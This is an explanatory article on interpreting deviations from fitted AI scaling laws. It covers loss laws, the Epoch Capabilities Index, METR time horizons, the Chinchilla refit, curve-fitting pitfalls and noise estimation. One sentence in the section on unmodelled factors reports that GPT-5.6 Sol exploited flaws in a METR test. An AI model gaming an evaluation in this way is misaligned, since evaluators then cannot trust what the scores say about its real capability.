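# How to interpret deviations from fitted AI scaling laws: noise, missing factors, wrong curves and real breaks

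## What a scaling law predicts and four readings of a miss

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to measurements of past AI systems and use to predict how another, usually larger, system will perform. The input is the computing power used in training, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the amount of training text. The output is an error rate, a test score or some measure of risk. Companies can usually afford only one full-scale training run, so they use these curves to plan it. Forecasters extend the curves to guess what AI will be able to do in a few years.

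Eventually, a system's result will differ from what the curve predicts. The difference may be due to chance. The curve may also leave out a factor that matters, or may always have had the wrong shape, or the systems may have started to behave differently. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and one data point is rarely enough to tell them apart.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, useful as long as the model design, data mixture, training algorithm and test procedure stay comparable. A miss can be the first sign that one of these has changed.

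### The power law and the loss law

The simplest scaling law is a power law, y = k · x^(−α). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − α · log x, so a power law plots as a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−α).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made such curves central to the field with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Loss is expressed in nats. With enough data, it fell as a power of the parameter count with an exponent of about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They saw no departure from the trend at its upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

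Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite training data. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND.

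For example, suppose E = 1.8, A = 400, B = 600 and a = b = 1/3. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 216 billion training tokens, the size term adds 400/2,000 = 0.2 and the data term adds 600/6,000 = 0.1, so the predicted loss is 2.10. Making both inputs eight times larger takes 64 times the compute and halves each term, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.95. On log-log axes, the loss curve bends as it nears E. If N and D grow in proportion, subtracting E from the loss makes the curve a straight line.

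Recent papers still use this form. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted it to language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it left to right. The exponents were close to those of ordinary models, but the optimal amount of training data for a given amount of compute was 2.2 to 6.7 times larger. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fitted it to runs that used the lowest-loss training settings for each pair of N and D. That law describes well-tuned runs, so a badly tuned run will have a higher loss than it predicts, for reasons unrelated to scale.

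### Three kinds of curve under one name

Scaling laws are most regular when they relate loss to scale, because loss is a continuous average over many tokens and the laboratory sets N and D itself.

People also use "scaling law" for a plot of benchmark score against scale or loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and its scores run from 0 to 100%, so a straight line can fit only over a limited range. Analysts usually fit an S-shaped curve, on which the same gain in ability changes the score a lot in the middle and hardly at all near the ends. Zhao adds that loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark jumps.

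The third kind is the time trend, a curve of scores against release date. Release date is a proxy for the combined effects of compute, data, algorithms and money, and nobody can rerun 2025 with one of them held fixed to isolate its effect. Most public argument about whether AI is ahead of schedule concerns time trends, mainly in two measures.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together, so that examiners can compare people who sat different exams. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models and the exams are benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

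expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the token count, as in the loss law) and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

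Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and a model's score can change when new results enter the joint fit. The calculation does not use release dates or compute, so a steady rise in scores over time is an empirical finding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the raw scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch's, according to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*.

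The other measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

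The time-horizon figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks values above 16 hours as unreliable on the suite in use through mid-2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

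### The residual and what goes into it

The residual is the observed value minus the fitted curve's prediction for the same input. If the larger invented model above has a loss of 2.00 where the loss law predicted 1.95, its residual is +0.05 nats. A positive residual means worse performance than predicted if the metric is loss, and better performance if it is a score. Doublings are a natural unit for residuals on a time-horizon trend. A model with a four-hour horizon where the trend predicts two hours is one doubling above the trend, or about seven months ahead if the horizon doubles every 207 days.

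Any observation then splits into four terms:

observed value = fitted curve + effect of missing factors + error of form + noise

Error of form is the gap between the fitted curve and the true relation at that input. It can arise in two ways, because a curve may have been the wrong shape from the start or may have stopped being right beyond some point. That gives four readings of a miss. (A faulty fit creates residuals of its own, so checking the fit has to come first.)

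Noise is whatever would differ if the same team retrained the same system or measured it again. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite, the values moved somewhat but generally stayed inside the earlier confidence intervals. Some of this error affects all models at once. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon.

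An unmodelled factor is a cause that varies between systems and is absent from the curve. In the best-known case, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the work of Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink) for all their models. That schedule was too long for short runs and made their loss higher than necessary. This contributed to the advice to put most extra compute into larger models. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla then beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget.

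Benchmark residuals can also point to such factors. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored above the prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They took this as weak evidence that the laboratories optimise for different things. The testing procedure can also be a factor. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

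Misspecification means that the mathematical form of the curve cannot match the true relation, whatever its coefficients. If the invented loss law is exactly true and there is no noise, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens has a loss of 2.40. Multiplying both quantities by eight at each step gives losses of 2.10, 1.95 and 1.875. An analyst who runs a pure power law through the first two points gets a factor of 0.875 per step and predicts 1.84 and then 1.61 for the next two. The misses are +0.11 and +0.27, and the last prediction lies below the irreducible loss. The systems follow the same law throughout, and the predictions miss because the analyst's curve has no floor.

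For example, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

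A regime change is a real change in the relation between input and outcome beyond some scale or date. It may be a level shift, where the outcome jumps once and then follows the old slope, or a slope change, where the rate of improvement changes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026 at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress.

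Misspecification differs from regime change in that a better single curve, supported by the earlier data, would have predicted the point. In the invented example, the loss law is such a curve, because fitting it to enough of the earlier models gives the later values. After a regime change, no curve that the earlier data supported would have predicted the point. The curve must be supported by the earlier data because a flexible enough curve can pass through any set of points after the fact.

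More than one reading can apply to the same point. A residual of +0.05 may come partly from an unlucky run, partly from a poorer data mixture and partly from a slight bend that the fitted curve doesn't capture. The choice of reading also depends on which inputs the model includes. If a new training method spreads through the industry, a trend fitted only to date will show a change in slope, but adding a variable for the method would identify the same change as the effect of a factor the first model left out.

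So ruling out noise doesn't show which of the other readings is right. Kwa and colleagues found o3 above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. If the trend and its usual scatter had held, a gap that large would turn up about six times in a thousand. They suggested that progress in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster. But o3 also belonged to a new class of models trained to reason at length before answering, a possible missing factor, and the climb from GPT-4's roughly four minutes crossed the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian later found.

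### What each reading predicts

| If the miss is | Rerun of the same system | Neighbouring scales or dates | Other metrics | Next larger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Lands near the curve on average | Points scatter on both sides | Little trace if the luck was in the measurement; a shared miss if it was in the training run | On the old curve |
| An unmodelled factor | Same miss until someone changes the factor | Off the curve wherever systems share the factor | A miss on the metrics that the factor affects | Off the curve only if it has the factor |
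| Misspecification | Same miss | A smooth bend, with residuals of one sign over long stretches | May differ, since each metric has its own curve | Usually a larger miss in the same direction |
| A regime change | Same miss | On the curve up to a breakpoint, off it afterwards | Often a break at about the same place on several metrics | Same miss after a level shift, a larger one after a slope change |

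A rerun can identify noise, but it doesn't help separate the other readings. Retesting a finished model reveals only the noise from testing; measuring the noise from training requires training the model again, which almost nobody does at the frontier. Misspecification and a slope change are the hardest readings to tell apart, because both produce misses that grow as systems get larger. The older points could help distinguish them, since those points should already show a bend if the curve was misspecified but not if the slope changed later. With only a handful of systems, even formal tests for a break may not settle the question.

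The choice of reading greatly affects the forecast. In the example of the model that reached four hours where the trend predicted two, a forecast two years ahead spans about 3.5 doublings at the 207-day pace. If the miss was noise, the old trend still holds and the forecast is about 23 hours. If it was a level shift, the forecast is about 46 hours. An unmodelled factor also gives about 46 hours if every later system keeps it, but 23 if later systems lack it. If the doubling time has halved, the forecast is about 530 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. If the curve was misspecified, there is no new forecast until someone fits a better curve to all the points, old and new. In that case, the old forecast is likely to be most wrong at the longest range.

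## Checking the fit before reading its residuals

A mistake in fitting the curve can make systems deviate from it even when their behavior hasn't changed. An analyst can check for such mistakes without training new models.

To fit the loss law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, an analyst picks the runs to include and decides how heavily to penalise each prediction error. A computer then searches for the values of E, A, B, a and b that give the lowest total penalty. This total is called the fitting loss, and it is separate from L, the loss of the models.

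### How errors in each step show up

The first step is choosing the runs, and those at the ends of the range matter most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows this by treating the fit as a straight line through log-log data. With five runs evenly spaced on a log scale and a forecast four steps beyond the last, a 1% error in the largest run moves the forecast by 1.4%. The same error in the smallest run moves the forecast by 1% in the opposite direction, while in the middle run it moves the forecast by only 0.2%. If the largest run is badly tuned, the error is hard to spot because the fitted line shifts towards that run, leaving only 40% of the error in its residual. The shift also makes forecasts increasingly wrong for bigger systems.

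A fitted curve's error also depends on which runs you fit it to. In *Skaling* (2026), fitting the Hoffmann formula to an L-shaped selection of runs instead of the full grid made its error on the most distant runs about four times larger.

The analyst next has to choose between raw and logarithmic units. A straight line in logs is easy to fit, but the analyst first has to subtract a guess for E from the loss. Suppose E is 1.8. An error of 0.01 on a loss of 1.95 is 0.5% of the loss but 7% of the 0.15 left after subtraction, so small errors in the best runs become large. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, advise against log-linear fitting for this reason, though they found it very common. A wrong guess for E also bends the line, which leaves residuals of one sign at both ends and the other sign in the middle.

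A milder option is to keep the full formula but compare the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, which treats errors as percentages. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) reports informally that this method extrapolates better than fitting in raw units.

The choice of penalty determines how much outliers influence the fit. Squared error gives large misses disproportionate weight. The Huber loss is z²/2 for a miss z no larger in size than a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond that, where it grows only linearly. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001 in log units. Suppose one run has a loss 70% above the curve while a typical run misses by 1%. The outlier adds about 2,800 times as much to the total penalty as the typical run under squared error, but 56 times as much under this Huber loss. Squared error therefore shifts the curve towards the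 outlier and leaves most of the ordinary runs on one side, while the Huber loss leaves the outlier with a large residual and the others near zero.

The search for the best parameters can also fail. It starts from a guess and adjusts the parameters to reduce the fitting loss until further steps bring too little improvement. The loss can have several local minima, so different starting values can lead to different answers, and a loose stopping rule can end the search before it reaches a minimum. Either failure leaves a pattern in the residuals that better parameters for the same formula would remove, whereas no parameters would remove a pattern caused by misspecification.

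Finally, authors round their parameters for publication. Even a small change to an exponent can matter, because the formula raises the number of tokens to that power. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens, and it shifts every prediction in the same direction.

### The Chinchilla replication

The last two errors both occurred in the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways, only one of which used the law. The law implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio they used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the law.

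Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't published their run-by-run results, so the replication team recovered them from a scatter plot. The team converted the figure to a vector format, read each run's model size and compute from its point's position, and got the loss by matching the point's colour to the scale beside the plot. The scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. The team recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and left five of them out of the main fit because they had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses.

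The residuals of the published formula were not centred on zero, mostly because b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone makes the predicted loss too high by about 0.08 nats for a run on 5 billion tokens and 0.03 nats for one on 500 billion. Someone using the printed formula would see models beat the prediction by less as the data grew, and could mistake this for diminishing returns.

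Restoring the missing digits closed 87% of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a curve fits) between the printed formula and the best fit. The remaining gap was still far too large for chance, with p around 10^−16. The refit gave noticeably different parameters:

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs (standard error) | Refit with the five outliers (standard error) |
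|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| b/(a + b) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.03) |

The last row gives the rate at which the best model size grows with compute. A value of 0.5 means that parameters and data should grow equally. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this rate, while the refit's 80% interval was about 50 times wider. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

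Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, then explained the error. The team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the search stopped before it reached the best fit. This also explained the narrow interval, which came from a bootstrap: they drew many samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and refitted the curve to each. Every refit stopped close to its starting values, so the results barely differed.

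Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) checked the replication's recovered data against the original PDF and reported extraction errors. But Borgeaud's confirmation doesn't depend on those data, and the refit made the formula agree with the other two methods, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the practical advice held up. However, the advice is less exact than a single ratio suggests, because for runs of 10^26 operations or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

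The error matters more for anyone who uses the formula to judge new models. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded original formula predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97. For a model with ten times as many of each, they predict 1.81 and 1.89. Models that followed the refit exactly would therefore have losses 0.05 and then 0.08 nats above the original's predictions, which would look as if scaling had started to slow down.

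### How often papers leave out the details

The replication was possible because the figure happened to contain the data. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that readers often can't check the fit. Forty-five of the papers gave a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 shared their analysis code and 17 released scores or model checkpoints. Most of the papers that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50. The majority of the surveyed papers did nothing meaningful to validate the law.

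Li and colleagues then fitted many curves, changing one choice at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, another team's published runs, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

On some of the data, the fit depended heavily on the search's starting values. On the Chinchilla data, a search that began at the published parameters ended almost exactly where it started, while a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit elsewhere. So anyone who checks a published law by starting from its own parameters may get them back even if a better fit exists.

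The choice of runs could determine the answer. When the researchers kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio for large models was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Removing the largest models also changed the recommendation a lot. The choice of penalty mattered less, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Adding measurements from partway through training only sometimes made the fits more stable.

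### Why the irreducible loss and the exponent trade off

Even a careful search can leave the parameters uncertain, because different combinations can produce nearly the same curve over the range of the data. The main trade-off is between the irreducible loss E and the exponent α in L = E + k · C^(−α), where L is the loss and C is compute relative to the smallest run. Curve 1 below is the invented law from the previous section, with E = 1.80, k = 0.60 and α = 0.167. Curve 2 has E = 1.60, k = 0.796 and α = 0.114.

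| Compute | Loss on curve 1 | Loss on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.400 | 2.396 |
| 4 | 2.276 | 2.280 |
| 16 | 2.178 | 2.180 |
| 64 | 2.100 | 2.095 |
| 6,400 | 1.939 | 1.893 |
| 640,000 | 1.865 | 1.773 |

On the four small runs, the curves are never more than 0.005 nats apart, which is less than the precision of the recovered Chinchilla data. When the curves are extrapolated a hundredfold, the gap grows to 0.046 nats. Reaching a loss of 1.90 takes about nine times as much compute on curve 1 as on curve 2. At the largest scale in the table, curve 2 is below the floor of curve 1.

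This is because the slope of the curve at any point is α × (L − E) per unit of log compute. At a loss of 2.25, that is 0.167 × 0.45 = 0.075 for curve 1 and 0.114 × 0.65 = 0.074 for curve 2. The data determine this product quite well, but only the slight bend in the curve separates α from E. Detecting the bend requires either a wide range of scales or very precise measurements.

The coefficients and exponents trade off in a similar way. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fitted a separate loss law for each of several training algorithms and found that A was strongly correlated with a, and B with b, even though the curves were similar. In the Chinchilla refit, adding five outliers made B six times larger and raised b, but hardly changed the recommended balance of parameters and data. A difference between two published exponents is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of system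 scale differently.

### Finding all the curves that fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a way to find every curve that fits almost as well as the best one. They call the existence of many such curves a Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman.

They first rewrite the law as L = E + K · r^s, where s is the logarithm of scale relative to the smallest run, K is the reducible loss at that run, and r = e^(−α). Raising E, K or r then never lowers the prediction for a run in the data. A box of parameter values sets a minimum and a maximum for each parameter. The three minimums together give the lowest prediction for each run, and the three maximums give the highest. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up the penalties for these misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the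 box.

The algorithm discards a box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far, and otherwise cuts it in half and repeats the calculation. Unlike a search from many starting points, this branch-and-bound search can prove that no fit within the chosen limits is much better than the one it found. A second search finds the range of forecasts at a larger scale by keeping the boxes that could contain a near-best fit and looking for the highest and lowest predictions among them.

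They first tested this on ten synthetic data points with 2% noise. Two curves had fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12%, and both were within 1% of the best possible fitting loss. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. They made this example difficult on purpose by generating the data from a curve with a break, so that several simple curves would fit.

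They also examined four real sets of runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Llama 3. Among curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer, estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread is avoidable, because the standard method's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so some of these curves are poor fits. Their version of the standard method averages the penalty and uses the software's default stopping rule, much like the original Chinchilla fit, which may explain part of the excess loss. The full spread could also be larger, because they found the extreme curves with a local search that could have missed more extreme ones. They didn't have enough compute to prove tight limits for the full five-parameter law.

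The exact factors are uncertain, but a single best-fit curve clearly gives a false sense of precision far beyond the data. A new model can miss that curve and still agree with another that fits the old runs equally well.

### A checklist for the fit

1. Plot the residuals against each input. They should centre on zero across the whole range. If they all lean one way, look for rounded parameters or a mismatch in how the authors counted tokens or parameters. If they show a pattern, refit the same formula before blaming its shape.
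2. Run the search from many starting points, with a strict stopping rule and unrounded parameters. Keep all the fits that are nearly as good as the best, and compare their forecasts for the new system. If its result lies within their range, the residual may come from the choice of fit alone.
3. Bootstrap the runs and refit each sample all the way to its best values. If the parameters hardly move from one sample to the next, suspect the search before trusting the narrow interval.
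4. Refit the curve without each run in turn, and predict the run left out. If dropping one run changes the new system's forecast by as much as its residual, check that run first.

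## Measuring how much noise to expect

Even a careful fit leaves residuals, because the same AI system rarely gets exactly the same score twice. Before looking for a cause, an analyst needs to know how large the residuals could be from chance alone.

### Random error and shared bias

Random error differs from one repetition to the next. An analyst can estimate it from replicates, which are repeated runs or measurements at the same setting. Averaging m independent replicates divides random error by √m but does not reduce any bias they all share. For example, if some of a test's questions leaked into a model's training data, the model's score will be too high however often the laboratory repeats the test, and the close agreement between repetitions will make the wrong score look reliable.

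A bias shifts the whole curve without changing the residuals if it affects all models equally. It creates a false residual if it affects the new model differently from the older ones, for example because the evaluators changed their software in between.

| Source of error | How to measure it | Standard error it adds | Bias that repetition misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Retrain with other starting weights and data orders | s, the standard deviation across runs | A training recipe that suits some model sizes better than others |
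| Checkpoint | Score the last several saved copies from one run | s across the copies | Anything that depends on that run's seed |
| Test items | Use the formula, or resample the items | √(p(1 − p)/n) | Leaked or unrepresentative items |
| Sampling of answers | Ask each question k times | √(v/(nk)) | Sampling settings that favour one model |
| Prompt and harness | Try m prompts or harnesses | s/√m across them | A style of prompt that they all share |
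| Human baselines | Time m people on each task | s/√m for each task, in log time | People who are all unusually fast or slow |
| Scoring rule | Rescore the same answers under each defensible rule | None; report the range | A flaw common to all the rules |

Here p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of test items. If the model gets an item right with probability q, the variance of a single answer is q(1 − q), and v is the average of this variance over all items. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. With one answer per item, the formula for test items already includes the error from sampling answers, so adding the sampling formula would count that error twice.

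### Training noise

The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to *Pythia*, a family of small open models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, but there were some exceptions, and a standard deviation describes rare bad runs poorly.

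Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.7 to 1.8 times the value measured from ten runs. With three runs, the interval is 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value.

A laboratory that can do only one training run can still get a good idea of which benchmarks are noisy from the variation between its last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared this variation with three other measures of noise on each benchmark: the spread from changing the initial weights, the spread from changing the data order, and the variation between checkpoints over a whole run. All three tracked it closely, with R² values of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95 respectively (1 would be a perfect linear relation).

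However, a high correlation between the spread across checkpoints and the spread across seeds doesn't mean that the two are equal. The first could always be half the second, and R² would still be 1. An analyst who uses checkpoints as a substitute for seeds should retrain a few small models with different seeds to find the conversion factor, and then has to assume that it holds at larger scales.

### Test items and repeated answers

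Suppose a model has 70% accuracy on a 200-item test. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points.

Asking each question several times reduces the standard error only up to a point. Suppose the model gets half of the 200 questions right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. With eight answers per question instead of one, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.0 points. More answers can't reduce it below 1.8, because the 200 questions are a sample of all those the test could have included. For accuracy on these 200 questions alone, the standard error is 2.7 points with one answer per question and 1.0 with eight.

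Related items carry less information than independent ones. If items come in groups of g and results within a group have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (g − 1)r). For 200 items in groups of four with r = 0.5, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.1 points.

When two models take the same test, the choice of items affects both scores. To compare the models, an analyst should subtract their scores item by item. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items. This is often much smaller than the error calculated by treating the two scores as independent. Epoch AI recently changed how it calculates the ECI, partly to help compare models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows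 direct comparisons between models.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is the range in which a new observation should fall. It has to account for both the noise in the new observation and the uncertainty about the curve. If these two errors are independent, their variances add.

Suppose a curve predicts 70% for a new model, which then scores 75% on the 200-item test. The sampling error is 3.2 points. If the seed adds 1.5 points and the curve's standard error at this scale is 2 points, the combined standard error is √(3.2² + 1.5² + 2²) = 4.1 points, so the 5-point miss is 1.2 standard errors. A miss at least this large, in either direction, would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The 95% prediction interval runs from 62% to 78%.

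A longer test would be of limited help. With 2,000 items, the sampling error falls to 1.0 point and the same miss becomes 1.9 standard errors. Even with unlimited items, the seed and the curve would contribute 2.5 points of error, so the miss could not exceed 2 standard errors. Reducing that remaining error requires more training runs.

The uncertainty of the curve grows with the distance of the forecast. For a straight line through n points, the standard error of a new observation at x₀ is

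s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

In this formula, s is the scatter of the points around the line and x̄ is the average of their inputs. The 1 under the root accounts for the noise in the new observation, and the other two terms account for the uncertainty about the line. Leaving out the 1 gives a confidence interval for the line itself, which people often mistake for a prediction interval.

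In the earlier case of five evenly spaced runs and a forecast four steps beyond the last, the standard error is 2.2s. Five points also give a poor estimate of s, so a 95% interval needs 3.2 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2, which makes it about ±7s. A band of ±2s around the line would be 3.5 times too narrow, and many ordinary results would be mistaken for deviations. The formula also assumes that the line has the right shape, so even ±7s understates the uncertainty.

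If the fitted points came from single runs on the same kind of test, s already includes seed and sampling noise, and adding them again would make the interval too wide. Estimating them separately is still useful for checking whether they explain all of s. In the example, the seed and the items together account for a scatter of 3.6 points, so if past models scatter around the curve by 6 points, something else must vary between them.

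### Many benchmarks and record-setting models

The more benchmarks an analyst checks, the more likely at least one is to show a large deviation by chance. If the noise is normally distributed, each result has a 95.4% chance of falling within two standard errors of its predicted value. The chance that all 20 results on 20 independent benchmarks fall within that range is 0.954^20, or 39%, so there is a 61% chance that at least one falls outside it. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, an analyst can divide 0.05 by 20 and require p < 0.0025 on each benchmark, or about 3 standard errors.

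Benchmark scores from the same model are not independent. A lucky training run can raise many of them at once, so several small deviations in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be from separate systems. The number of comparisons is also often larger than it looks. Someone who finds a striking result after checking several models, metrics and starting dates has made all those comparisons, even if they report only one.

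Selection also affects which models get onto the chart. Time trends often include only models that set a record when they came out, and a model is more likely to set a record if its errors happened to be positive. Suppose ten models appear in the same quarter, all with true ability exactly on the curve and independent errors of 3.6 points. The best of them will on average score 5.5 points above the curve. A 5-point residual from a record-setter is then completely ordinary. (The effect is smaller in practice because models that take the same test share some of their errors.)

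An analyst can correct a residual for measurement error by shrinking it. If models' true abilities vary around the curve with standard deviation τ and the measurement error has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of how far a model's true ability lies above the curve is its residual multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ = 3 and σ = 3.6, the estimate for a model with a 5-point residual is about 2 points. Retesting the model on new items would remove the luck from the original items, but not from its training run.

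Fitting the curve to record-setters alone only partly solves the problem, because the selection then raises the whole curve. The residuals will centre on zero as long as the noise and the number of competing models stay constant. If either grows, the selection will raise later points more than earlier ones, and the trend will look steeper than it is.

Noise can also look like improvement within a single task. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, careful checking showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. An agent that tries many changes and keeps whichever looks fastest will tend to pick lucky timings, so its gains need to be measured again.

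### How METR's time horizon amplifies noise

METR's time horizon is subject to nearly all of these errors, and the way it converts scores into hours makes them larger. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model succeeds at a task:

success rate = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR typically runs each model eight times on each task and fits h and β separately for every model. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

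Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. At that slope, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 60% doubles the estimated horizon. With a β of 1.2, the same increase would lengthen the horizon by only 40%. The suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so a ten-point change in the success rate on those tasks corresponds to about three tasks.

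Failures on easy tasks affect the slope of the fitted curve and therefore the horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell even though the altered results were strictly better, because the steeper curve crosses 50% earlier.

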